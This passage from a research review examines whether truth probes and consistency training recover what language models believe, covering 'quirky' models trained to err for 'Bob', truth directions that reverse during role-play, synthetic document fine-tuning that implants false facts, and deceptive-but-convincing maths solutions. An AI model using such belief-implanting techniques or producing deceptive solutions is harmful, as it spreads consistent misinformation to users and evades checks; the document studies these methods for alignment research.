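Cluster-Norm can remove an opinion only if the opinion changes the average of the two halves. Alice's opinion did, because the prompt stated it. A question about learning styles does not state which answer most people would give. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

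### Models that make mistakes for Bob

The main evidence that probes can separate truth from what is asserted comes from models deliberately trained to make errors. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model gives the answers it learned from correct labels when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, but follows a rule that produces systematic errors when the name is "Bob".

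| Question | Bob's rule for answering yes |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | The first digit is one higher than it should be |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | The city lies east of the Greenwich meridian |
| Is this review positive? | The review contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |

Bob therefore accepts that 21 + 34 = 65, rejects that 21 + 34 = 55, and places Sydney in the Northern Hemisphere. His rules give a definite answer to every question, so his opinions satisfy the CCS loss as well as the truth does.

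In the key test, Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check simple answers from a model that is behaving well, and then have to rely on the probe for hard questions when the model is not. The score is the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

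gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − AUROC_Bob) / (AUROC_Alice − AUROC_Bob)

AUROC_Bob, which averaged 0.53, comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. AUROC_Alice, which averaged 0.87, comes from a probe trained on the right answers in Alice's contexts. A probe that matched Bob's opinions would recover about 0 per cent of the gap between the two, and one that tracked the truth as well in Bob's contexts as in Alice's would recover 100 per cent.

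| Probe | Data used to fit it | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled, on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Labelled, on the question alone | Alice's easy questions | 68% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Top component | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Top component | All questions, both characters | 36% |
| CCS | All questions, both characters | 15% |

The best labelled probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on questions harder than any it had trained on, in contexts where the model's output was wrong. When only the character changed and the questions got no harder, the best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap. The models therefore still had a usable representation of the right answer when they gave Bob's answer.

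CCS also recovered more than half of the gap when it was trained only on Alice's easy questions. But a method without labels is useful because it can train on any question, including those that people can't check. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on a larger set that added both Bob's contexts and harder questions, the recovered share dropped to 15 per cent, an AUROC of roughly 0.58. They conclude that CCS gains nothing directly from being unsupervised. Because both changes were made at once, it isn't clear which caused the drop.

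CCS also did much worse when Mallen and colleagues rewrote the training questions in ten or more styles. On Mistral 7B, the share of the gap it recovered fell from 67 per cent to slightly below zero, while the share recovered by the labelled probe on contrast pairs fell only from 87 to 83 per cent. Ending every varied prompt with the same standard question brought CCS back to 52 per cent.

One finding does favour the unsupervised methods. Labelled probes on a model's later layers sometimes switched to predicting its output, and gave Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. Those on the middle layers mostly kept predicting the truth. CCS and the top component rarely made this switch on any layer, and if they predicted the truth well in Alice's contexts, they usually did so in Bob's too. Mallen and colleagues suggest building this tendency into a labelled method.

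It is unclear how far this success extends to ordinary misconceptions. The models learned Bob's errors late, through fine-tuning, after they had already learned from a great deal of text, and each quirky model still needed the right answers for Alice. Fine-tuning that changes few weights might leave the original computation intact, but that does not fully explain the success, because adjusting all the weights lowered the average share recovered only from 56 to 53 per cent. If most writers share a misconception, the training text may have no counterpart to Alice and may seldom require the right answer, so training would do less to make the model compute it.

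The successful probes also relied on information other than logical consistency. The experimenters chose contexts in which the model was answering correctly, and they used known answers to Alice's easy questions to fit the labelled probes and to decide which side of each unsupervised probe meant "true".

### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

Bob's influence comes from a single name in the prompt, but a longer conversation can do more. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B. They used labelled questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, to find a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. They then measured what happened along that direction as a conversation went on.

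In Lampinen and colleagues' first conversation, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for false answers. After a couple of examples, the direction had reversed, and wrong answers scored higher than right ones. The researchers suspected that the direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the right one. So they added opposite-day prompts to the training data and fitted a new direction that did not reverse on opposite day.

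The new direction also reversed, but only on some subjects. In one script, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Afterwards, the direction still separated right answers from wrong ones on general science, but it scored wrong answers about chakras as more factual than right ones. The model's own answers changed in much the same way.

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the chakra conversation |
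|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 63% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The role the model plays seems to affect the scores more than the content does. In a script where two copies of a model argue over whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written had much less effect. When Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange to the chakra script in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the direction moved part of the way back. They interpret these results as role-play rather than a change in what the model fundamentally believes.

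They also ran CCS 100 times, and 70 of the runs produced probes that classified general facts with at least 90 per cent accuracy when there was no conversation. After a long conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance even on general facts, which the labelled direction still classified well. A negation test would not have detected the problem, because a probe that reverses every answer is just as consistent as before.

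These results are hard to reconcile with those from the quirky models, where probes could still read the truth when the model answered as Bob. Choosing a better layer would not remove the conflict, because the reversal appeared in Gemma about as soon as facts became readable and persisted through the later layers. Model size may explain part of the difference, since the reversal was clear in the 27-billion and 12-billion versions of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. But among the quirky models, probes recovered more of the truth as the models became more capable. Bob also has a fixed rule for each kind of question, whereas the chakra conversation builds up a position that the model then keeps defending. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and their chakra results carry more weight than their results on a model's consciousness, because questions about consciousness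 have no settled answers.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports results closer to those from the quirky models. It tested models with historical personas on statements that people of the persona's era believed. Prompts, examples and fine-tuning all produced convincing characters without substantially changing how truth probes scored the statements. More intensive character training shifted the scores, most clearly in the larger model. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, had a larger and broader effect than any role-play. The paper acknowledges that its probes may track something merely related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

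On this evidence, a persona can change either a model's output alone or both its output and its truth feature. Nobody has yet given a rule for predicting which will happen.

### False facts taught through consistent documents

A persona at least leaves the model's other contexts alone. Training on false documents can change what a model treats as true everywhere. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a technique called synthetic document fine-tuning to teach models claims such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. It works as follows:

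1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model write tens of thousands of varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. Fine-tune the target model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The shared description keeps the documents from contradicting one another. They amount to a large body of testimony that is unanimous, consistent and false.

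Slocum and colleagues then fitted an ordinary truth probe to the activations of the retrained model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using general-knowledge statements. They counted an implanted claim as successful only if the probe classified it as true and the original fact as false. Most claims passed, except those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. For the claims that passed, the probe's classifications of the two statements had swapped, so they were as consistent after the training as before.

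A truth probe can also give this reading when a model does not hold the claim very firmly. Slocum and colleagues obtained similar scores just by putting a persuasive false statement in the prompt. Under pressure, the prompted models often gave the claim up, while the models trained on documents usually defended it through several rounds of argument. The researchers also told a retrained model, Qwen3 32B, to reason critically about the question and look for contradictions with other facts it knew, but up to about 1,200 tokens of such reasoning made almost no difference to its answers.

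In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues checked whether *any* linear feature could pick out the implanted falsehoods. They taught a smaller Llama model 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and also used 20 facts it already knew. They tested a probe on each of the 60 facts after training it on the other 59 with the correct labels. The probe detected most of the false facts, but it missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

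Even where this probe succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the claim. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe relied partly on a feature for how normal a text seemed, so it might have been detecting where a claim came from. It also needed labels for other implanted facts, which nobody would have if the false documents had gone unnoticed.

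Some of this supports the case for consistency, because beliefs with many logical connections may be harder to overwrite. A claim about cake temperatures conflicts with little else, whereas a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law conflicts with much of physics. The model that learned the gravity claim used it to solve problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. But the true law of gravity also appears far more often in ordinary text than, for example, the details of a golfer's career, so the experiment can't separate the effects of logic and repetition.

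Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured belief in another way. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely, and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up. These words were common when the original Qwen3-8B processed a false claim in its prompt. Training the model on documents that assumed one false claim made the words rare for that claim, but they remained common for other false claims.

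Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model on documents about many false claims, each preceded by its claim in a special tag, to make the model accept whatever appeared in the tag. After training on 10,000 claims, the model acted on new false claims in 86 per cent of simple questions without mentioning the tag, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. The lens showed little sign of falsehood for these new claims either. When challenged, however, the model abandoned them more readily than a model trained on documents about the specific claim, so the lens, like the probes, can miss a difference in how firmly a model holds a belief.

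In the original models, the truth probe of Slocum and colleagues often rated a falsehood in the prompt as true, while the Jacobian lens showed it as false. The models and prompts were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat either readout as the model's real opinion.

### How many truth-like features there are

These experiments bear on the dispute over how many candidates remain after a search for consistency. Burns predicts in his essay that there will be few enough for a little extra information to pick out the truth, whereas Farquhar and colleagues expect the candidates to include the beliefs of many different groups.

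A few questions can be enough to narrow down a long list of candidates. Suppose a search returned 16 candidates, one of which was the truth. If each question with a known answer ruled out half of those remaining, four questions would be enough, and a list of 1,024 would need only ten. The difficulty is finding questions on which the candidates disagree and people know the right answer. If the only two candidates were the truth and the opinion of the best-informed people, nobody might be able to tell which was which, because both would give the same answer to every question those people can settle.

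Burns's plan worked in the quirky models, where conditions were favourable. Bob's rule and the truth were both available, and the experimenters had reliable answers from Alice's contexts. A probe fitted to those answers mostly kept tracking the truth when Bob appeared. The failure to find Alice's implied opinion in smaller models also suggests that not every character in a prompt has an opinion that seriously competes with the truth.

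Farquhar and colleagues showed that a planted opinion can become the most prominent feature in a large model, but they did not show that models carry a separate feature for each real group's beliefs. Their clearest result may be due to matching words, and their result for Alice's implied opinion comes mainly from one model. None of the experiments described here counted the features that represent the beliefs of real groups.

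Counting may be the wrong approach. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites work in which truth has a range of directions, from general to subject-specific, rather than a single one. It also assumes that a model's behaviour carries over between situations through the persona the model has adopted. If both are right, a probe could find a blend of truth and persona that can't be counted as either.

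Lampinen and colleagues' results create a more practical problem for Burns's plan, because a list is useful only if its entries keep their meaning. Someone who identified Gemma's factuality direction before the chakra conversation and rechecked it afterwards with general science questions would have found that it still worked. Only questions about chakras would have revealed the reversal. The anchor questions therefore have to cover the subject on which the model might have changed, which in practice may be the subject people know least about.

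Implanted facts are awkward for both sides because a probe can give a false answer without tracking a rival feature. Burns wanted to recover what a model believes. When a probe labels the claim that cakes bake at 450°F as true, it may have correctly recovered the model's belief, and the answer is wrong because the documents used to implant that belief were wrong.

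## Training models to be consistent: what happens to truth

Unlike probing, training changes a model's weights, so it can correct a falsehood that the model has learned to treat as true. Several research groups have trained language models to contradict themselves less and then measured whether their answers also became more accurate. Some methods supply facts from outside, and others use only what the model already produces.

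### Turning an entailment into a penalty

Training lowers a penalty in small steps, so the penalty has to change smoothly with the model's probabilities. But a pair of yes-or-no judgments either obeys a logical rule or breaks it. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, turn the rule into a smooth penalty called a "semantic loss". This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model's judgments obey the rule, calculated as if the judgments were independent random draws.

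If *s* entails *t*, the only forbidden combination is a true *s* with a false *t*. The loss is therefore

−log[1 − P(*s*)(1 − P(*t*))].

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "People use only 10 per cent of their brains" and 0.3 to "People use less than half of their brains". The first claim implies the second. The chance of breaking this rule is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the loss is −log 0.44, or 0.82 with natural logarithms. Training can reduce the loss to 0.17 by raising the second probability to 0.8, or to 0.24 by lowering the first to 0.3. Both changes make the probabilities coherent, but the one that keeps the myth has the lower loss.

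The loss also rewards confidence. If two statements each have probability 0.5, they obey the entailment rule, but the loss is still 0.29 because independent draws would break the rule a quarter of the time. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption can bias what a model learns. A model that answers "yes" to everything has zero loss on entailments, since it never accepts *s* while rejecting *t*.

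### What the labelled facts contribute

Calanzone and colleagues call their trained models LoCo-LMs, short for "logically consistent". The facts and rules come from BeliefBank, a collection of statements about plants, animals and objects. A typical rule is that if an albatross is a bird, then an albatross can fly. Such rules contain knowledge about the world as well as logic, because the meaning of "bird" doesn't guarantee flight.

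The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 7B under several constraints. In the table, factuality is an F1 score, which reaches 1 when a model accepts all the true statements and no false ones. The other columns give the share of cases in which the model's own answers obeyed a rule.

| Training | Factuality | Obeys negation | Obeys implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Labelled facts, no logic | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
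| Negation rule only | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Implications, with the first statement's truth value given | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Both rules, with the same truth values | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The third row is the closest to a test of logic alone, because the negation rule doesn't specify which statement in a pair is true. Negation consistency rose from 0.34 to 0.48, while factuality fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The paper's text describes a gain in factuality for all the LoCo-LMs, but its figures show this loss. Consistency with implications also fell, so becoming more consistent with one rule didn't make the model more logical in general.

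Factuality rose only when the training included truth values. If the first statement of an implication is known to be true, the second must be true too, so the loss amounts to ordinary training on two true sentences. The model in the fourth row became almost perfectly factual this way, but it also broke the negation rule 99 per cent of the time. A model can evidently judge positive statements accurately and still mishandle almost all of their negations.

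Logical rules do help when known facts are scarce. In another experiment, the team trained Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on a limited set of facts. Ordinary training reduced its factuality from 0.81 to 0.03, because about 90 per cent of the facts were labelled false and the model learned to reject nearly everything. Training with implications raised it to 0.96. When the team supplied three-quarters of a fuller set of facts, ordinary training reached 0.97 and training with implications 0.95, so the advantage disappeared. This fits the earlier arithmetic about anchors, in which a few known facts settled many others through entailment.

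The method depends on the facts and rules being right. Calanzone and colleagues warn that someone could train a model on invalid rules to steer it towards chosen conclusions.

### Logic as a weighted vote

In *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a small network called LOVER on a language model's activations. They use no labels and leave the language model unchanged, which makes their method a close relative of CCS. CCS can handle only yes-or-no questions, whereas LOVER is a verifier that chooses among many worked solutions to a problem.

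The language model first writes several solutions, and the researchers group them by final answer. Whether each solution is correct is a latent variable, and the network's probabilities for these variables have to meet three constraints:

- *Negation.* The researchers add "This is a true answer." to one copy of a solution and "This is a false answer." to another. The two copies must receive opposite, confident probabilities, as in CCS.
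- *Within groups.* Solutions that reach the same final answer must receive the same probability.
- *Between groups.* If you take one solution from each group, the probabilities must add up to one. An extra penalty discourages the network from spreading the probability evenly.

The last constraint goes beyond logic by assuming that the problem has exactly one right answer and that the model has found it. The second assumption is false whenever all the sampled solutions are wrong.

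LOVER can choose the answer given by the single most probable solution, or it can add up the probabilities of the solutions that give each answer and choose the answer with the highest total. Adding gives extra weight to popular answers. If six solutions give 42, each with a probability of 0.4, their total is 2.4. Three solutions that give 40, each with a probability of 0.7, total only 2.1, so LOVER chooses 42 even though the network assigns a higher probability to each solution for 40. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

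| Model | Majority vote | LOVER, best solution | LOVER, added up | Same network trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.8% | 50.4% | 53.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0% | 70.6% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.5% | 83.5% | 91.4% | 92.1% |

With adding, LOVER beats a plain vote on every model. Without it, LOVER does worse than the vote on two of the three models. Much of its success therefore comes from counting answers. Wang and colleagues describe the method as an optimised, weighted form of voting.

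The constraints still improve accuracy. On Mistral, accuracy with the best-solution rule fell from 50.4 to 34.8 per cent without the negation constraint and to 38.1 per cent without the between-group constraint. In the second case, the network tended to label every solution correct, which the negation constraint allows. When LOVER added up the probabilities instead, removing any one constraint lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points, because the vote made up for most of the loss.

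### Deductive Closure Training

A model may know two things without having drawn the conclusion that follows from them. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from it, and Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, train a model on an approximation of it:

1. Start with a seed statement, either from a trusted source or written by the model.
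2. Ask the model to write statements that the seed implies and others that contradict it.
3. Ask the model how probable each statement is on its own.
4. Find the most probable set of true/false labels that respects all the implications and contradictions.
5. Fine-tune the model on the results.

Step 4 keeps a trusted seed true, but it can overturn a seed that the model wrote. Suppose the model gives "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" a probability of 0.6. It gives 0.3 to an implied statement, that the UK is famous for country music, and 0.8 to a contradictory one, that the music began in the American South. If the seed is true, the labels score 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If it is false, the best labels score 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The method therefore rejects the seed, even though the model initially gave it a probability above 0.5.

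The same procedure can reinforce a shared misconception. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the seed claim that pupils learn better in their preferred learning style, 0.7 to an implied claim about "visual learners", and 0.2 to the contradictory claim that matching lessons to styles makes no difference. Accepting the seed scores 0.8 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.448, while rejecting it scores at most 0.112. The procedure therefore trains the model on the misconception and its consequences.

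Akyürek and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about people, places and things. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Source of the seeds | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None (a prompt with four examples) | 71.7% |
| The model | On its most probable seeds only | 80.0% |
| The model | On implications and contradictions, without step 4 | 77.5% |
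| The model | Full method | 83.5% |
| 20 labelled claims | Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.2% |
| 20 labelled claims | Full method | 80.6% |
| Both | Full method | 84.9% |

Seeds from the model gave an accuracy about 3 points higher than trusted seeds, which is no larger than the uncertainty on either figure. But they also produced 586 training statements, compared with 40 from the trusted seeds. Using both sources gave the highest accuracy, which suggests that each adds something.

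Training on the model's own most probable seeds, without using logic, accounts for 8 of the 12 points of unsupervised gain. Step 4 appears to add 6 points, based on a comparison of the full method with the version that omits it, but three runs of each provide only moderately good evidence.

A second test measured consistency separately, using 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". Because of this pairing, we can also calculate from the reported figures how often the model rejected both claims.

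| Training | Accepts both | Rejects both (calculated) | Both right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Most probable seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% | 72.0% |
| Implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% | 73.0% |

Training on contradictions was the most effective way to reduce how often the model accepted both claims in a pair, but it did not improve accuracy. Compared with training on seeds alone, the share of pairs in which the model accepted both claims fell by 8.4 points, while the share in which it rejected both rose by 8.0, so it mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another. Rejecting both claims about where Zendaya grew up isn't a contradiction, because she could have grown up in a third country. A test that counts only contradictions would therefore show an improvement.

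Akyürek and colleagues also prove that their method improves the answer to a question if the seeds that lead to that question are right with probability at least *p*\*, and if seeing a correct seed raises the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least 1/*p*\*. If *p*\* is 0.8 and the model currently gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time, a correct seed has to raise this to at least 50 per cent, since 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The proof uses a simplified version of the method that skips the consistency check in step 4, so the guarantee depends on the seeds being mostly right, not on that check. On a subject where the model's seeds repeat a popular mistake, the first condition is likely to fail.

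When its seed statements are trusted, Deductive Closure Training spreads their content to the model's related answers, even if the statements are false. In one benchmark, Llama 2 was trained on invented facts and asked questions that required combining them with other knowledge. With 10 invented facts, the model answered 0.7 per cent of the questions in line with the new information after ordinary fine-tuning, and 41.7 per cent after the best version of Deductive Closure Training. This is useful for updating a model when, for example, a country changes its prime minister. It would also help someone plant a falsehood, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that their technique could make models better at generating logically consistent misinformation.

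### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method that did much better than CCS on common misconceptions, relies less on logic. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere judge a set of true/false labels by hiding each one in turn, showing the model all the other labelled examples and recording the probability it gives to the hidden label. The score for the whole set is

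*U* = α × (sum of the logarithms of these probabilities) − (number of inconsistent pairs).

The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the labels follow one idea the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness. The second term applies simple rules, for example that two different answers to a question can't both be true. The researchers included it because labelling everything "true" would also make the labels very predictable.

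The search for a high-scoring set works like this:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, preferably one with a logical connection to those already labelled, and give it the label that the model considers most probable.
3. If the new label creates an inconsistency, try every consistent way of labelling the pair and keep the best.
4. Accept the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls, accept it with a probability that is smaller for larger falls and shrinks as the search goes on.

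The search can relabel earlier examples, so it can correct early mistakes. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

The logical term carries little weight in this score. The researchers start with α at 50. At that setting, a drop in the probability of one label from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the score by about 9 points, while an inconsistent pair lowers it by 2, because the formula counts each pair in both orders. Maximising *U* alone left many inconsistencies, which is why the search has its third step.

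Fine-tuning on ICM's labels gave accuracy only 1.1 points lower than fine-tuning on the correct answers, on both school mathematics and TruthfulQA. For judging which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless, training on ICM's labels gave accuracy 2.5 points higher than training on crowd workers' labels. The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels. Another Anthropic model scored it about the same overall as an assistant trained with those labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

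Consistency and accuracy were clearly separate on a task where the model had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were perfectly consistent, never changing their answer when the posts were swapped, but they were right only 60 per cent of the time. ICM's labels followed the same rule and led to 79.7 per cent accuracy, so the extra accuracy has to come from what the model had learned about writing.

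The researchers also removed the logical term. This made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on the chatbot comparisons the search almost always collapsed into giving every example the same label. They conclude that the logical term mainly prevents such collapses and that mutual predictability is the most important term. Mutual predictability may also enforce looser, probabilistic connections that nobody could write down as rules.

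The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence so far that a method without labels can favour truth over popular belief. A method that labelled each claim by what most people think would also be consistent, but it would score badly on a benchmark built from misconceptions. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, truth was evidently easier to recognise than popular belief in these questions. The result calls for caution because the benchmark dates from 2021 and may be in Llama's training text, which the researchers could not access. Its misconceptions are also well known as misconceptions, so the text that a model learns from contains plenty of debunking.

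ICM fails when the model doesn't readily recognise the desired idea. The researchers invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Labels based on which poem mentioned the sun would have been consistent, but the prompt gave the model no reason to look for them.

### Stress tests with rival features

If labels settle on the idea that a model recognises most easily, they could track another prominent idea instead of truth. Canavan and colleagues tested this in 2026 with bootstrapped few-shot prompting, a simpler relative of ICM. The model labels some examples, then relabels them over several rounds, with its previous labels included in each new prompt. The labels are about as accurate as ICM's and take much less compute to produce. The researchers compared this method with CCS and other probes on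 Llama 3.1 8B.

In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and the researchers added an irrelevant feature to one of them at random. When the feature was a mention in the prompt that a character agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy generally fell by less than 5 points with extra punctuation and by less than 2 with a change of tense.

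Another test used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for accuracy and, separately, for political leaning, which was unrelated to accuracy. Every method found political leaning when the question was about that. But when the question was about factual correctness, every method except one kind of probe still gave labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. That probe combined many principal components of the activations.

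Political views are among the consistent alternatives to truth that Farquhar and colleagues had expected. Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model, so the size of the effect with those methods is unknown.

### Coherence as joint predictability

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It uses "coherence" in its own sense, to mean how probable a whole set of answers is according to a model. To calculate it, you multiply together the probability of each answer given the answers before it, then take the logarithm. The definition doesn't require logical consistency, so contradictory answers can score well if the model gives them a high probability of occurring together.

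In their example, 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70 per cent put mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on chips, split equally among the four combinations. Mustard is therefore more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, by 35 per cent to 30, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on chips by the same margin. But only 17.5 per cent of people combine mustard with ketchup, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair of answers. ICM's measure also favours mayonnaise, because each mayonnaise answer predicts the other with certainty, while mustard predicts ketchup only half the time.

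The most coherent answers are also those with the shortest description, because an efficient code uses about −log₂ *p* bits for something with probability *p*. The mayonnaise pair needs 1.7 bits and the mustard pair 2.5. In statistics, penalising long descriptions is a standard form of regularisation, which stops a learner from fitting chance patterns in its data. A description's length depends on the prior, the probabilities on which the code is based.

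Theorem 5.5 is about which prior to use. A learner has *N* labelled examples and picks the answers with the best accuracy on them minus a penalty for description length. Let *P* be the prior, let *Q* be any probability distribution over complete sets of answers, and let *L* = log₂(1/δ), where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Then, for very small δ,

accuracy ≥ (average accuracy under *Q*) − √(2*L*/*N*) + √((2 + o(1))/(*NL*)) × [H(*Q*) − KL(*Q* ‖ *P*)].

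H(*Q*) is the entropy of *Q*, which measures how varied its answers are. KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) is the number of extra bits needed to describe answers from *Q* with a code designed for *P*, and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero. The prior *P* appears only in the KL term, so if *Q* is the distribution that generated the data, the guarantee is strongest when *P* is as close as possible to *Q*. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest prior available.

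The effect on the bound can be small. With 10,000 examples and *L* = 100, the second term subtracts 14 percentage points, and a prior that saves 5 bits adds back 0.7 points. Qiu and colleagues point out that a method that maximises a lower bound isn't necessarily the best in practice, and they haven't compared coherence with other kinds of regularisation. The theorem also assumes labelled examples. They conjecture that optimising coherence alone gives an equivalent result, and support this with a heuristic argument.

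The more basic limit is in the definition of accuracy. For a set of answers π, it is

α(π) = Pr[π(*s*) = π\*(*s*)],

where *s* is a random question and π\* is a set of answers drawn from the data-generating distribution. Accuracy therefore means agreement with whatever produced the data. If verified solutions to mathematics problems produced it, this is agreement with the truth. If the answers came from the American public, of whom 93 per cent believe in learning styles, a model that affirmed the belief would have an accuracy of 0.93 on that question and a model that denied it 0.07. A model pretrained on human text is a good prior in this theory because it approximates what people write, so the guarantee concerns truth only where people mostly write the truth.

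Qiu and colleagues discuss the objection that their method could settle on a coherent conspiracy theory. They reply that the prior contains the knowledge in the pretraining data, so falsehoods that conflict with that data will have low coherence. They add that stronger reasoning should expose subtle contradictions. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the right set of beliefs. Their reply is convincing for fringe theories, which conflict with most of the text, but not for mistakes that most of the text repeats, because the prior favors them.

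Qiu and colleagues' experiments, which they call preliminary, are more encouraging. In one, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A tiny judge model, Qwen3 0.6B, assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions individually. But the honest solutions made each other more probable, and this measure separated honest from deceptive solutions better than individual probability did. Qiu and colleagues suggest that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. The documents Slocum and colleagues used to implant false facts are a counterexample, since tens of thousands of them repeated the same false story without conflict.

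In another experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems, using its other answers as examples. In the best setting, accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent after 40 rounds. Accuracy at each run's best round averaged 45.9 per cent, so it often peaked and then fell, although picking the best round of a noisy series also inflates that figure. Early versions sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of answers, and the researchers prevented this by mixing in answers from the original prompt. On new problems, accuracy rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

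A third experiment compared priors and found that coherence under larger base models, which have had only pretraining, better tracked the quality of other models' answers. It measured quality by LMArena, a ranking based on which replies users prefer. This ranking is an assertion variable of a kind, so it can't show whether coherence tracks truth where users are mistaken.

### Removing the listener's influence

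Consistency can also mean giving the same answer whoever is asking. To train a model against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), developers can record the model's answer to a neutral question, then train the model to give that answer when the prompt also contains the user's opinion. The same procedure makes a model consistent across paraphrases by training it to give its answer to one wording for all the others, and neither version needs labels.

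Training a model to give the same answer whatever opinion the user states removes one way its answers can depend on what people assert. It doesn't change the answer the model gives when the user states no opinion, which can still reflect what most writers say. For example, a model that endorses the theory of learning styles when asked neutrally, but gives way when a sceptical psychologist objects, will learn to keep endorsing it.

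Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time when asked neutrally, and adopts the user's opinion half the time when the user states one. It will then be right 90 per cent of the time when that opinion is correct and 40 per cent of the time when it is wrong.

| Share of users who are right | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
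| 90% | 85% | 80% |

Training makes the model equally accurate for everyone. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on how often the users were right, because the model no longer picks up either their mistakes or their knowledge. A better-designed model would treat a user's statement as testimony and weigh it by the user's likely reliability, as in the bridge example. It would then change its answer for only some speakers, so a strict rule of giving everyone the same answer would penalise it.

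### Rewarding the majority answer

When a model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, its most common answer can serve as a training target. The model answers the question many times and is rewarded for each attempt that matches that answer. Related methods reward a model for concentrating its probability on fewer answers. The studies of this kind that *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* cites deal mainly with mathematics and code.

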